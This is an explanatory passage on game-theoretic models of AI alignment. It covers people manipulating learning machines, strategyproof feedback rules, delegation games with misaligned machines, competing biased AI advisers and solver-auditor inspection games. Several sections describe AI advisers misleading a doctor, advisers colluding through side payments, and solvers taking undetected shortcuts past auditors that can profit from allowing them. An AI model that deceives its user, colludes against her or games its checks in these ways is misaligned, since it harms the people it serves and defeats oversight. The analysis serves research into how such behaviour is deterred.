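In one example, a household robot cooks one dish for Ana and Ben. The payoffs come from a footnote in a follow-up paper by Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020).

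| | Curry | Pasta | Fish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Sum | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

Suppose the robot asks Ana and Ben to each divide one point among the dishes, then cooks the dish with the highest total. If both are honest, it cooks pasta and each gets 0.4. If Ana instead puts her whole point on curry, the totals are 1 for curry, 0.4 for pasta and 0.6 for fish, so the robot cooks curry. Ana gets 0.6 and Ben gets nothing. If Ben also puts his whole point on fish, curry and fish tie, the robot picks one at random, and each gets 0.3 on average. Each cell below gives Ana's payoff, then Ben's.

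| | Ben is honest | Ben exaggerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana is honest** | 0.4, 0.4 | 0, 0.6 |
| **Ana exaggerates** | 0.6, 0 | 0.3, 0.3 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, with exaggeration as the dominant strategy.

With a third person, Ana's best report depends on what the others do. If Ben puts his point on fish and Cleo puts hers on pasta, Ana creates a three-way tie by backing curry, which is worth 1/3 to her on average. She does better by backing pasta, which then wins and gives her 0.4. If Cleo backs curry, Ana should back curry too.

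### Gibbard's theorem

A procedure for making a group decision is *straightforward* if every person has a dominant strategy, whatever their payoffs, so nobody needs to guess what the others will do. The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved in 1973 that any straightforward procedure that uses no chance and has at least three possible outcomes must let one person dictate the result.

*Straightforwardness of Game Forms with Lotteries as Outcomes* (Gibbard, 1978) shows that every straightforward procedure involving chance amounts to a lottery over two kinds of procedure: those in which only one person can influence the outcome, and those that have only two possible outcomes. In the two-person dinner, for example, Ana and Ben each have a dominant strategy of putting the whole point on their favourite. The robot then in effect picks Ana or Ben at random and cooks that person's favourite.

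The theorem assumes that people may have any payoffs over a finite set of outcomes, and that their actions matter to them only through the outcome. The second assumption is crucial here. If Ana's demonstrations affect her payoff only by changing what the robot later does, they are votes and the theorem applies, but it doesn't apply directly if she also has to eat what she cooks during a demonstration.

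Fickinger and colleagues show that manipulation is easy to work out against a common learning method, which makes the machine's behaviour match the average features of all the demonstrations. If Ben's demonstration scores 0.2 on some feature and Ana wants the average to be 0.8, she should aim for 1.4 in her own. The paper gives an algorithm that quickly finds the feasible demonstration closest to such a target.

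### The bandit apprentice game

Fickinger and colleagues study how much people are discouraged from misleading the machine when doing so lowers their own payoff. Their "bandit apprentice" game is named after the multi-armed bandit, a standard problem in which a player repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs. In their game, the people know their own payoffs, and the machine observes only their choices.

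In the simplest version, each person first chooses an option in each of *T* rounds and receives its payoff each time. The machine then treats each person's most frequent choice as their favourite. It picks the most common favourite, and everyone receives their own payoff from that option.

Suppose Ana cooks dinner *T* times before the robot cooks once. Each time she cooks pasta instead of curry, she loses 0.2. To hide that curry is her favourite, she must cook something else at least half the time, so she loses at least 0.1*T* in total. Changing the robot's choice can gain her at most 0.6, the difference in payoff between her best and worst dishes. If *T* is greater than 6, she would lose more by misleading the robot than she could gain, so she cooks curry every time. In general, a person does best by choosing honestly if *T* exceeds 2*R*/*Δ*, where *R* is the payoff from their favourite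 option and *Δ* is the difference between their best and second-best payoffs.

The follow-up paper calls a game **collegial** if people obtain a large enough share of their payoff through their own actions. Suppose each person acts once and gives their own action *β* times as much weight as the machine's. Let *M* be the highest possible payoff and *γ* the smallest gap between anyone's best and second-best payoffs. A misleading action then costs at least *βγ*, and changing the machine's choice gains at most *M*. Honesty is therefore a dominant strategy whenever

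*β* > *M*/*γ*.

For Ana and Ben, the threshold is 0.6/0.2 = 3. This is high enough for any rule the machine might use to turn demonstrations into a choice, and a particular rule may need a much lower one. In the three-person example, Ana gained 0.4 − 1/3, or about 0.07, by backing pasta. If she had to eat pasta first, she would lose 0.2*β*, so she would choose honestly for any *β* above 1/3. Fickinger and colleagues calculate that, with three people choosing among three options by plurality vote, a third of a person's possible payoff functions give a reason to vote strategically when *β* is 0, compared with a ninth when *β* is 1.

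Honesty in this sense means choosing what is best for oneself, as if the robot were not watching. The condition therefore rules out helpful teaching as well as deception, and the person with the paperclips would go back to making two staples. The robot also learns only each person's favourite. If Ana always cooks curry and Ben always cooks fish, the robot cannot discover that pasta has the highest total payoff.

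### Sharing control

Fickinger and colleagues propose a mechanism that gets people to reveal their full rankings. The machine gives each person control in turn, once per round, and carries out a choice only if that person has not made it before. Once Ana has had curry, asking for it again brings her nothing, so she moves on to pasta. In the model, people value earlier payoffs more, so they choose in order of preference, starting with their favourite.

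An option gets 1 point each time someone chooses it in the first round, 1/2 in the second, 1/3 in the third, and so on. After each round, the machine has a small chance of stopping and picking an option completely at random. These chances add up to one half. If the machine never stops early, it picks an option with probability proportional to its points.

For Ana and Ben, curry and fish get 4/3 points each and pasta gets 1. The robot chooses pasta about 30% of the time, and the sum of payoffs averages 0.66, compared with 0.8 if it always chose pasta. In the worst case with *M* options, the best possible sum exceeds the mechanism's average sum by a factor of at most order √(*M* log *M*).

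Gibbard's theorem still applies to this mechanism. Picking an option in proportion to its points is equivalent to picking a person at random and then an option from that person's list, with higher-ranked options more likely. This is a lottery over procedures, each controlled by one person, so nobody can improve the final draw by giving a false ranking. The drawback is that the machine gets no information about how strongly anyone prefers one option to another.

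### When the machine's actions matter more

The calculations so far assume the machine acts only once. If the robot goes on to cook *K* dinners, Ana can gain up to 0.6*K* by misleading it, so the guarantee requires *T* to exceed 6*K*. For a robot that will cook 1,000 dinners, she would first have to cook more than 6,000 herself. The guarantee also requires many rounds when a person is nearly indifferent between dishes. Someone who values two dishes at 0.50 and 0.49 loses so little by choosing the less preferred one that the guarantee requires more than 100 rounds even for a single robot dinner.

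The guarantee is therefore weakest where the machine is most useful. Fickinger and colleagues prove that if people put little enough weight on their own actions, the only straightforward rules that don't use chance are again dictatorships and rules that choose between two outcomes. The follow-up paper gives the example of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users in 2016. Within a day, pranksters had taught it to make racist comments, and they faced no consequences for doing so. Fickinger and colleagues argue that this would not have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where offensive posts have consequences.

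### Maximising something other than the sum

A machine could instead maximise the payoff of whoever is worst off. In the two-person dinner, this stops the exaggeration. Ben reports that curry is worth 0 to him, so the lowest payoff from curry is 0 whatever Ana says, and the robot cooks pasta.

A machine that tries to maximise the payoff of the worst-off person cannot, in general, rely on people to report their payoffs honestly. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two people and two options. The first person values the options at 0.5 and 0.75, and the second values them at 0.5 and 0.375. The machine should choose the first option, which gives the worse-off person 0.5 instead of 0.375. But if the first person claims that the first option is worth nothing to her, the machine chooses the second, and she gets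 0.75 instead of 0.5.

Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that any *strategyproof* method, meaning one that makes honest reporting a dominant strategy, can achieve as little as 1/*k* of the best possible total payoff for *k* people. Suppose each person has a different favourite worth 1, and all share a second choice worth almost 1. Following one person's preferences yields a total of about 1, while the shared second choice would yield almost *k*.

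### Feedback that trains a shared model

The same problem can arise in reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which annotators compare pairs of answers and a developer trains a language model towards the ones they prefer. The survey *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats annotators as strategic once they understand how the developer combines their comparisons.

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose taking the median of people's preferences on each feature of the model's behaviour, such as how formal its answers are. Someone who wants more formality than the median cannot raise it by exaggerating. The developer must be able to adjust each feature independently, which is impossible when the options are fixed, such as three set dishes. A small incentive to misreport remains because the developer has to estimate preferences from limited data, but it shrinks as each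 person compares more answers.

In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) study a narrower class of preferences than Gibbard did, in which each person's payoff is a weighted sum of known features. They prove that honesty is then a dominant strategy if the model settles each question by a vote that counts which answer each person prefers but not how strongly. One such rule is to follow a randomly chosen person, and a single model can reproduce that rule's average effect by answering with suitable probabilities.

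Their analysis also covers the usual practice of pooling everyone's comparisons. If the training questions resemble those the model later faces, pooling has the same average effect as answering each question by copying a random annotator's choice. This is strategyproof only in the limit where people always pick the answer they prefer. Someone whose mild preference would normally have them pick an answer 70% of the time can gain by picking it every time.

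Following the preferences of a randomly chosen person can, in the worst case, lose almost all of the achievable sum of payoffs, because a majority's weak preference can override a minority's very strong one. Wojtowicz and colleagues found only limited losses in four datasets of real preferences, on kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language-model answers. These datasets record what people preferred, not how often they would try to manipulate a model.

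Developers can discourage misreporting more easily when they can check the answers later. Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, consider drivers who report traffic conditions that road sensors later confirm or contradict. They prove that giving more weight to people whose past reports were accurate makes honesty the best strategy. However, no sensor can check whether Ana really prefers curry. Their evidence that people misreport comes from related settings, such as weather forecasters who overstate the chance of rain and online workers who lie about their background to get better-paid tasks.

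## Machines whose payoffs differ from those of the people they act for

If Ana and Ben each had their own robot, they would not have to compete for the favour of a shared one. But the two robots would have to deal with each other, and each might have different payoffs from its owner. Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024) call this a **delegation game** in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*. Each person hands a decision to one machine and takes no further part. The model has two payoff tables for the same outcomes, one for the machines and one for the people. The machines choose by their own table, and the people's table shows how well the people do as a result.

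### Two vehicles and their passengers

In the main example, two self-driving vehicles each carry one passenger and choose between route A, the autobahn, and route B, along the beachfront. A vehicle gets a payoff of 6 for taking A and 2 for taking B. Because of congestion, each loses 3 if both take A and 2 if both take B. The passengers have different tastes.

| First vehicle | Second vehicle | Vehicles' payoffs | Passengers' payoffs | Passengers' total |
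|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 3, 3 | 2, 3 | 5 |
| A | B | 6, 2 | 3, 3 | 6 |
| B | A | 2, 6 | 4, 6 | 10 |
| B | B | 0, 0 | 3, 0 | 3 |

Route A, the autobahn, is dominant for both vehicles. If the other vehicle takes A, a vehicle gets 3 from A and 2 from B, the beachfront route. If the other takes B, it gets 6 from A and 0 from B. Both therefore take the autobahn, and their passengers get 2 and 3. The passengers would get 4 and 6, the highest payoff for each, if the first vehicle took the beachfront and the second the autobahn. The passengers therefore agree on the best outcome, but the vehicles' interests conflict because each does best with the autobahn to itself.

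Each vehicle now has its own passenger's payoffs. If the second vehicle takes A, the first gets 4 from B and 2 from A; if the second takes B, the first gets 3 either way. If the first vehicle takes B, the second gets 6 from A and nothing from B; if the first takes A, the second gets 3 either way. The passengers' best outcome, with the first vehicle on B and the second on A, is now an equilibrium. The reverse is also an equilibrium, because neither vehicle gains by switching alone, but it gives the passengers only 3 each. This second equilibrium is fragile, since the first vehicle does strictly better on B if there is any chance that the second will take A.

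If the designer changes only the first vehicle's payoffs, the second still takes A whatever happens, and the first responds with B. The passengers get 4 and 6 in the only equilibrium, so correcting the first vehicle alone is more reliable here than correcting both. If the designer changes only the second vehicle's payoffs, the first still takes A and the second gets 3 from either route, which leaves the passengers with a total between 5 and 6. The second passenger gains 3 from the correction of the first vehicle but nothing from the correction of their own.

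### Four measures

Because rescaling payoffs or adding a constant leaves preferences unchanged, Sourbut and colleagues first standardise each set of payoffs, by subtracting a central value and dividing by the size of what remains. **Individual alignment** is then

1 − ½ × (distance between the machine's and the person's standardised payoffs).

Alignment is 1 if the two have identical preferences and 0 if they have opposite ones. For the vehicles, let the central value be the midpoint of the range, which is 3 for every party, and let the size be the largest absolute value after subtracting 3. Going down the table, the first vehicle's payoffs become 0, 1, −1/3 and −1, and its passenger's become −1, 0, 1 and 0. The largest gap between them is 4/3, in the third row, so the first vehicle's alignment is 1/3. The second vehicle's largest gap is 1/3, so its alignment is 5/6.

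Using the largest gap keeps the arithmetic simple, but it can give a score of 0 to payoffs that are not exact opposites. In their experiments, Sourbut and colleagues use the square root of the sum of the squared gaps, with the average payoff as the central value. Alignment then depends only on the correlation between the two sets of payoffs. The two vehicles score about 0.24 and 0.90 on this version. Uncorrelated payoffs score 0.29, so a score of 0.5 indicates a positive correlation even though it is the midpoint of the scale.

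**Collective alignment** measures how much the machines agree. It is 1 minus their typical distance from the weighted average of their standardised payoffs. Machines with larger payoffs count for more in both the average and the distance. The measure is 1 if all the machines have the same preferences, and 0 in a zero-sum game, where gains and losses cancel and the average is the same for every outcome. The formula gives 1/3 for the vehicles and 5/8 for the passengers.

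The other two measures describe how the machines play, so the payoff tables alone don't determine them. **Individual capability** is the share of the available payoff that a machine obtains, given what the others are doing:

(actual payoff − worst possible) / (best possible − worst possible).

If the second vehicle takes A, the first can get 3 or 2. If the first chose by coin flip, it would average 2.5, which gives a capability of 0.5.

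**Collective capability** measures how far the machines get by working together, on a scale from 0 (their total payoff in the worst Nash equilibrium) to 1 (their highest possible total). The vehicles' only equilibrium gives them a total of 6, and their highest total is 8, so a total of 7 would mean a collective capability of 0.5. If the machines make individual mistakes, 0 is instead the total in the worst outcome consistent with those mistakes. The measure is the same whether the machines cooperate by communicating, making commitments or following a norm.

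### Which combinations are enough

Even if each machine is perfectly capable and perfectly aligned with the person it acts for, the people may fare badly. If the people's own payoffs form a Prisoner's Dilemma, machines that share those payoffs and respond perfectly to each other will both defect. Sourbut and colleagues show that the people's combined payoff can then fall almost all the way from the best conceivable total to the worst.

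Adding high collective alignment doesn't prevent large losses. In the Traveller's Dilemma, two players each name a price between 2 and 100. Both receive the lower price, plus 2 for whoever named it and minus 2 for the other, with no adjustment if the prices match. The players' payoffs never differ by more than 4, so their interests are very close. But if both name 100, either can get 101 by naming 99, and the same reasoning applies at every price above 2. In the only equilibrium, each gets 2 instead of 100. As the range of prices grows, collective alignment and the share of the possible total that the players lose both approach 1.

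Small individual mistakes can also combine to do great damage. Suppose two machines get 100 each if both choose the first of three options. If one chooses the second option, the other gets 1, 0.99 or 0 for choosing its first, second or third option. When both choose the second option, each gets 0.99, which is 99% of the most it could have got given the other's choice, but only about 1% of the 100 it would have got if both had chosen the first.

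It is also not enough for the machines to cooperate well. The vehicles reach their highest total payoff, 8, whenever they take different routes. The passengers' total is 10 if the first vehicle takes the beachfront and 6 if the second does, but vehicles that consider only their own total have no reason to choose the first arrangement over the second.

If individual and collective capability are both 1, the machines reach their own highest total payoff. If individual alignment is also 1, the outcome is Pareto-optimal for the people, meaning no other outcome would make one of them better off without making another worse off. Sourbut and colleagues point out that this guarantees the people's highest total only if the machines' payoffs also match the people's in scale, up to one common factor.

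Suppose two assistants are arranging a meeting for their owners. A morning slot is worth 3 to the first owner and nothing to the second, and an afternoon slot is worth nothing to the first and 5 to the second. The first assistant's payoffs are 10 times its owner's, and the second's equal its owner's. Both assistants are perfectly aligned with their owners. But if they maximise the sum of their own payoffs, they compare 30 with 5 and choose the morning, and the owners get a total of 3 instead of 5. The scale of a machine's payoffs makes no difference when it acts alone, but it determines how much its owner's interests count in a joint decision. Unequal weights could also come from the instructions people give or from the terms on which the machines trade.

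### The bound on people's losses

Sourbut and colleagues combine these results in a bound on the people's loss, which is the gap between their highest possible total and the total they get:

loss ≤ misalignment + the machines' own shortfall + mismatched scales.

The misalignment term is the sum, over all the people, of 4*Kmᵢ*(1 − *IAᵢ*). Here *IAᵢ* is the alignment between person *i* and their machine, *mᵢ* is the size of that person's payoffs before standardising, and *K* is a constant that depends on how distance is measured. In any one outcome, the person's and the machine's standardised payoffs differ by at most *K* times the distance between the two sets of payoffs. The factor of 4 arises because this distance is 2(1 − *IAᵢ*) and the difference can count twice, once in the outcome that occurs and once in the outcome that would have been best.

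The second term covers individual mistakes and failures to cooperate, converted to the scale of the people's payoffs. The third disappears if the ratio of the size of a person's payoffs to the size of their machine's is the same for every pair, or if all the machines have identical preferences. The people's own collective alignment limits how far their highest total payoff can fall below the total they would have if each got their favourite outcome.

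In the vehicle example, *K* is 1 and the passengers' payoffs have sizes 1 and 3. Misalignment contributes 4 × (1 × 2/3 + 3 × 1/6), or about 4.7, and the other two terms together add about 2.7, giving a bound of about 7.3. The passengers lose 5, and the most they could lose in any row of the table is 7, so the bound does not exclude any outcome in the table. It becomes informative when the machines are closer to full alignment.

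### Experiments on random games

Sourbut and colleagues tested the measures on randomly generated games. They varied one measure from 0 to 1 while holding the others at 0.9, and generated 25 games with about ten outcomes each at every step. They averaged the people's total payoff over all the outcomes that the machines' capabilities allowed. The people did better as each measure rose. Alignment mattered more than capability, which they attribute to the ease of coordinating in small games. The overall pattern held in games with up to 1,000 outcomes and with the fixed measures set anywhere from 0 to 1, although the bounds became looser in larger games and at lower settings.

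In another 100,000 simulated games, mismatched scales reduced the people's total payoff even when the machines were perfectly aligned and reached their own highest total. These simulations are more a check on the mathematics than a forecast, because their payoffs are random. Real settings such as traffic or trade have a structure that may make cooperation much harder or much easier than in a typical random game.

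The last experiment tested whether an observer could estimate the measures from a limited sample of outcomes and payoffs. In 100 random games of various sizes, with up to 10,000 outcomes, alignment was far easier to estimate than capability. An observer can estimate alignment by comparing a machine's payoffs with a person's in whatever outcomes occur, but estimating capability requires knowing what else the machine could have achieved. For example, a vehicle that always takes the autobahn provides no data about the beachfront. The observer also has to watch the machines alone and together, because a machine that performs well alone may cooperate badly.

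### When a misaligned machine serves its owner better

The model takes the machines' payoffs as given. Economists who study *strategic delegation* have long considered how people choose them, and this choice gives people a reason to want some misalignment. Take the two people from the first section who want to meet. Each gets 10 for meeting at their preferred place, B for the first person and A for the second, and 8 for meeting at the other. Suppose the first person sends a machine that is scored only for going to B. If the second person's machine has this information and shares its owner's payoffs, both machines go to B and the first person gets 10. With an aligned machine, the first person might have got only 8. But if the second person sends a machine scored only for going to A, the machines go to different places and both people get nothing. Both are then worse off than if they had sent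 aligned machines that managed to meet.

### One user and several competing advisers

In the vehicle example, the machines' conflicting payoffs hurt the passengers. But when machines only give advice and a person decides, conflict between the machines can protect that person. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) studies a user who consults several AI systems, none of which needs to share her payoffs. One example is a doctor advised by systems that drug companies built or sponsored.

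The model is a Stackelberg game with several leaders. Each provider first commits to a conversation rule, a complete plan for how its system responds to whatever the user has said so far. This represents a company deploying a model with fixed weights. The user, who knows all the rules, then decides how to question the systems and how to act on their answers. Since the providers can predict her response, they are in effect playing a game against each other. Collina and colleagues ask how well the user does in the Nash equilibria of that game. All the systems have the same information, some of which the user lacks, and she may know things that they don't.

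Suppose 40% of patients need drug X and 60% need drug Y. A doctor cannot tell which drug a patient needs. She gets a payoff of 10 for prescribing the right drug and 0 for the wrong one. Each drug's maker runs an adviser that can identify the right drug for each patient. An adviser's payoff equals the doctor's, plus 12 if she prescribes its maker's drug.

| Prescription | Doctor | X's adviser | Y's adviser | Advisers' average |
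|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, correct | 10 | 22 | 10 | 16 |
| X, wrong | 0 | 12 | 0 | 6 |
| Y, correct | 10 | 10 | 22 | 16 |
| Y, wrong | 0 | 0 | 12 | 6 |

Each adviser gets more from a wrong prescription of its own drug than from a correct prescription of the other. If only X's adviser is available, it does best by recommending X to every patient who needs it and to two thirds of those who need Y. A recommendation of X is then right half the time, which is just enough for the doctor to follow it. She prescribes correctly for 60% of patients and averages 6, the same as she would get by ignoring the adviser and always prescribing Y. If only Y's adviser is available, it does best by revealing nothing, because the doctor then always prescribes Y and again averages 6.

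#### The convex hull condition

The **convex hull** of the advisers' payoffs is the set of all their weighted averages, with weights *wᵢ* that are never negative and add up to 1. Collina and colleagues require that some point in this set, adjusted by a constant *c*, come within *ε* of the user's payoff:

|*w*₁*U*₁ + … + *wₖUₖ* + *c* − *u*| ≤ *ε*

for every action she might take and every state of the world. Here *Uᵢ* is adviser *i*'s payoff and *u* is the user's. In the drug example, the average with equal weights is the doctor's payoff plus 6 in every row. With *c* = −6 the match is exact, so *ε* is 0, even though neither adviser is close to being aligned with her.

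To see why this helps her, suppose that in some equilibrium the doctor averages *D* and prescribes X to a fraction *x* of patients. X's adviser gets *D* + 12*x*, and Y's gets *D* + 12(1 − *x*). Either adviser could switch to telling the truth. The doctor would then get 10 and prescribe X to 40% of patients, which would bring X's adviser 14.8 and Y's 17.2. In an equilibrium neither can gain by switching, so

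*D* + 12*x* ≥ 14.8 and *D* + 12(1 − *x*) ≥ 17.2.

Adding these gives 2*D* + 12 ≥ 32, so *D* is at least 10. Every equilibrium therefore gives the doctor as much as an honest adviser would. For example, it is not an equilibrium for X's adviser to mislead her as before while Y's adviser reveals nothing, because Y's adviser gets only 8.4 and could get 17.2 by telling the truth. It is an equilibrium for both advisers to tell the truth, because neither can change her decisions by lying alone.

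The bonuses don't have to be equal. If X's adviser gets a bonus of 24 and nothing else changes, weights of 1/3 and 2/3 make the bonuses cancel, and the doctor still gets 10. But if the designer of Y's adviser pays its bonus for prescriptions of X too, no set of weights removes the bias. One adviser can then mislead the doctor while the other reveals nothing. Neither adviser gains by changing its rule, and the doctor's average falls back to 6.

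#### Three guarantees

Collina and colleagues' first theorem extends this argument to any number of advisers and to conversations of many rounds. If a perfectly aligned adviser could lead the user to her best action, then her expected payoff in every equilibrium is within 2*ε* of what she would get with that adviser. The proof requires that the user act the same way whichever adviser turns honest, which she does if honesty reveals the best action.

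The second theorem needs an aligned adviser only to teach the user roughly how much each action is worth. When two actions are nearly tied, a tiny difference in what she learns from one adviser or another could reverse her choice. The theorem therefore has her report her beliefs honestly and choose at random, with better actions more likely, much as the error-prone human did in the off-switch game. Small differences in belief then cause only small changes in behaviour. Compared with consulting a single aligned adviser and choosing in the same random way, she loses at most 2*ε* + *δ*, where *δ* measures how much her behaviour depends on which adviser turns honest.

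The user has to balance two losses. Let *λ* measure how strongly she favours the better of two actions, with payoffs between 0 and 1. Choosing at random in this way loses her at most (log 2)/*λ*. If her estimates are accurate to within 0.001, *δ* is at most e^(0.004*λ*) − 1. At *λ* = 10 these limits are about 0.07 and 0.04. At *λ* = 100 the limit on her loss from random choice falls below 0.01, but the limit on *δ* rises to 0.49, which leaves little of the guarantee.

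The third theorem uses a different procedure, in which the user tests every adviser, estimates how well she would do with each one alone, and then consults only the best. In equilibrium, she does nearly as well as she would with a perfectly aligned adviser, with no further assumptions about what anyone knows. If an adviser adopted the aligned rule, she would choose it unless another adviser already served her equally well, and she would then act the same way whichever adviser it was. The procedure thus provides the condition that the first theorem assumes.

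#### Evidence that the condition can hold

Collina and colleagues tested whether a weighted average of AI judgements can match a target better than any single system does. In the first test, a language model with a hand-written prompt played the human and rated 1,000 scenarios from ETHICS, a dataset of moral situations. Paraphrases of the prompt produced 100 AI "personas", which rated the same scenarios. The second test used people's average film ratings from the MovieLens dataset as the target, again with 100 prompt variations. The third compared individuals' answers to opinion surveys with those of language models. In all three, the best weighted average was substantially closer to the target than the best single system.

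A weighted average cannot do worse than the best single system on the data used to choose the weights, because it could put all its weight on that system. The finding that matters is therefore the size of the improvement. Paraphrased prompts are a favourable test, since their errors are likely to scatter around the original and cancel out. The survey data are a harder test because the targets are real people's opinions. But in every case the "payoffs" are a model's answers to questions, while the theorems concern what a provider maximises when deciding how its system should advise people.

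Collina and colleagues also simulated the version in which the user picks one adviser, letting the providers repeatedly switch to their best responses. The user always did at least as well as the theory predicted, and sometimes much better.

#### Shared bias, private knowledge and collusion

The convex hull condition fails when all the providers are biased in the same direction. Collina and colleagues describe the drug companies' biases as zero-sum because each drug has a single maker, which is true if the doctor must prescribe one of the drugs. If she can also prescribe nothing, the advisers' average payoff in the example exceeds hers by 6 for either drug and equals hers for no drug. The closest match then has *ε* = 3, and the theorem guarantees only that she loses no more than 6 of her 10. More advisers would help only if some of them had a reason to recommend no treatment. Language-model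 providers could have a similar shared bias if they all earned more when people used their systems more.

The advisers must also have the same information. If only X's maker knows which patients need which drug, Y's adviser can't tell the doctor the truth because it doesn't know it. X's adviser can then mislead her as it did when it was alone, and she averages 6, although every party's payoffs are the same as before. The user must also know the rules the providers have committed to. A provider that could quietly change its model after she had tested it would be like the controller in check-or-trust, who announces a check and then skips it.

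The theorems concern Nash equilibria, in which each adviser considers changing only its own rule, so they do not cover collusion. The convex hull condition still gives some protection against collusion when it holds exactly. Any joint plan that makes the user worse off lowers the weighted average of the advisers' payoffs, so at least one adviser with a positive weight must lose. In the original drug example, giving X to a patient who needs Y raises the payoff of X's adviser by 2 and lowers that of Y's adviser by 22, compared with the correct prescription.

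Side payments can remove this protection. Suppose X's bonus is 36 and Y's is still 12. The condition holds exactly, with weights of 1/4 and 3/4, so the doctor still gets 10 in every Nash equilibrium. But each patient who gets X instead of Y now brings X's adviser 26 more and Y's adviser 22 less. If X's maker pays Y's maker 24 for each such patient, both makers gain 2 and the doctor loses 10. Y's maker could take the money and tell the doctor the truth anyway, so the arrangement would last only if the two companies had an enforceable contract or enough future business with each other.

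## A designer who sets penalties for a solver and its auditor

The doctor in the drug example benefited from a conflict between her advisers. A designer who controls machines' scores can create such a conflict on purpose by rewarding one machine for finding faults in another's work. In these models, the subordinate is a **solver**, which produces answers or finished jobs, and the controller is an **auditor**, which checks them for mistakes. The designer chooses how much the solver loses and how much the auditor gains when the auditor catches a mistake.

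### The inspection game

In check-or-trust, the auditor announced its choice and had to keep to it. Without that commitment, each party chooses without seeing what the other chose, and the example becomes an **inspection game**. Suppose the designer still scores the auditor on true quality, but also pays it a bounty *b* and fines the solver *F* for each shortcut the auditor catches. Each cell gives the solver's payoff, then the auditor's.

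| | Auditor checks | Auditor trusts |
|---|---|---|
| **Solver is careful** | 3, 3 | 3, 4 |
| **Solver takes a shortcut** | −*F*, *b* − 1 | 5, 0 |

If *b* is more than 1, there is no equilibrium in which each party sticks to one action. If the auditor always checks, the solver is careful, and the auditor could gain 1 by not checking. If the auditor never checks, the solver takes shortcuts, and the auditor could gain by catching one. Both parties therefore randomise in equilibrium.

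Let *q* be the probability that the auditor checks. A shortcut brings the solver 5(1 − *q*) − *Fq* on average, and careful work brings 3. The two are equal when

*q* = 2/(5 + *F*).

Let *p* be the probability that the solver takes a shortcut. Checking always reduces the auditor's payoff by 1, and it brings *b* when there is a shortcut to find. The auditor is indifferent when *pb* = 1, so

*p* = 1/*b*.

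The fine appears only in the formula for checking, and the bounty only in the formula for shortcuts.

| Fine *F* | Bounty *b* | Jobs checked | Jobs with shortcuts | Jobs with undetected shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 40% | 50% | 30% |
| 5 | 2 | 20% | 50% | 40% |
| 0 | 5 | 40% | 20% | 12% |
| 5 | 5 | 20% | 20% | 16% |

Raising the fine from 0 to 5 halves the checking but doesn't change the number of shortcuts, so more of them go undetected. Raising the bounty from 2 to 5 cuts shortcuts from 50% of jobs to 20%. The larger bounty costs the designer no more, because the auditor collects *b* on a fraction *q*/*b* of jobs, which averages *q* per job whatever the size of the bounty.

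If the designer scored the auditor on accepted jobs instead of true quality, the auditor would also give up 4 whenever it caught a shortcut. The solver would then take shortcuts with probability 1/(*b* − 4), so each bounty would have to be 4 higher to have the same effect.

### Becker's rational offender

The usual argument for heavy fines comes from the economist Gary Becker, who in 1968 modelled offenders as weighing the gain from a crime against the chance of detection and the severity of the punishment. Suppose the auditor checks 40% of jobs regardless of what the solver does. With a fine of 5, a shortcut brings the solver 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 5 = 1 on average, while careful work brings 3, so the solver would stop taking shortcuts.

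Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, objects that this treats an opponent like the weather. Rain doesn't depend on whether people go out, but police patrols do depend on whether drivers speed. He calls the mistake the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, after the castaway who behaved as if he were alone until he found a footprint. If a higher fine makes drivers slow down, the police have less reason to patrol. Fewer patrols then make speeding attractive again, and at the new equilibrium people speed as often as before.

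The same applies to rewards for good behaviour. If the solver's payoff for careful work were 4 instead of 3, with no fine, the auditor would check 20% of jobs instead of 40%, and the solver would take as many shortcuts as before. Tsebelis concludes that a lawmaker who wants fewer violations has to change the enforcers' payoffs.

In support, he cites a 1978 review for the US National Academy of Sciences, which found no rigorous confirmation that penalties deter crime. This is weak support, because failing to measure an effect is different from finding that there is none. Agarwal and colleagues point to later laboratory experiments that fit the theory only in part. Heavier punishment reduced inspection, but it also reduced offending more than the mixed equilibrium predicts.

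### When a larger fine does deter

The result fails if the auditor can commit to a rate of checking. With no fine, committing to check slightly more than 40% of jobs makes careful work the solver's best response, so the solver takes no shortcuts. The auditor's average payoff is then about 3.6, compared with 2 in the inspection game with a bounty of 2. A fine of 5 halves the checking needed to prevent shortcuts, to slightly more than 20% of jobs, and raises the auditor's average payoff to about 3.8.

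Tsebelis argues that his result also holds when the police move first, because police who patrolled more than the equilibrium rate would want to cut back once drivers obeyed the law. His argument holds for police who can change their patrol rate later, but not for police who have committed to one.

Very large bounties are dangerous, though, when the auditor can commit to a checking rate. With no fine and a bounty of 12, if the auditor commits to checking slightly less than 40% of jobs, the solver takes a shortcut every time and the auditor averages about 0.4 × 11 = 4.4. This is more than the 3.6 it gets by preventing shortcuts, so it does better by allowing them and collecting bounties on the ones it catches. The same is true for any bounty above 10.

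The result also holds only if the fine doesn't affect the auditor's payoff. If the auditor keeps the fines it collects, its reward for a catch is *b* + *F*. With *b* = 2, raising *F* from 0 to 5 then cuts the rate of shortcuts from 50% to about 14%.

In *Crime and Punishment*, Bianco, Ordeshook and Tsebelis (1990) debated whether a two-player, single-round game is an adequate model. Bianco argued for a repeated game. Repetition can partly replace commitment, because an auditor that skips checks in one round may face more shortcuts in later rounds.

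### The solver, the auditor and the designer

In *Alignment as Equilibrium Design*, Hazan (2026) proposes treating AI training as a problem of this kind. A designer would choose rewards and penalties that make good behaviour the equilibrium, instead of asking whether a model has good values. Agarwal and colleagues, including Hazan, develop the idea into a model and an experiment.

The solver receives a task and either answers or abstains. If it answers, the auditor either flags the answer as wrong or stays silent. A flag triggers a resolution step, such as a human review or a debate between AI systems. This step is more accurate than the auditor but more expensive. The designer then rewards or penalises both machines according to the verdict.

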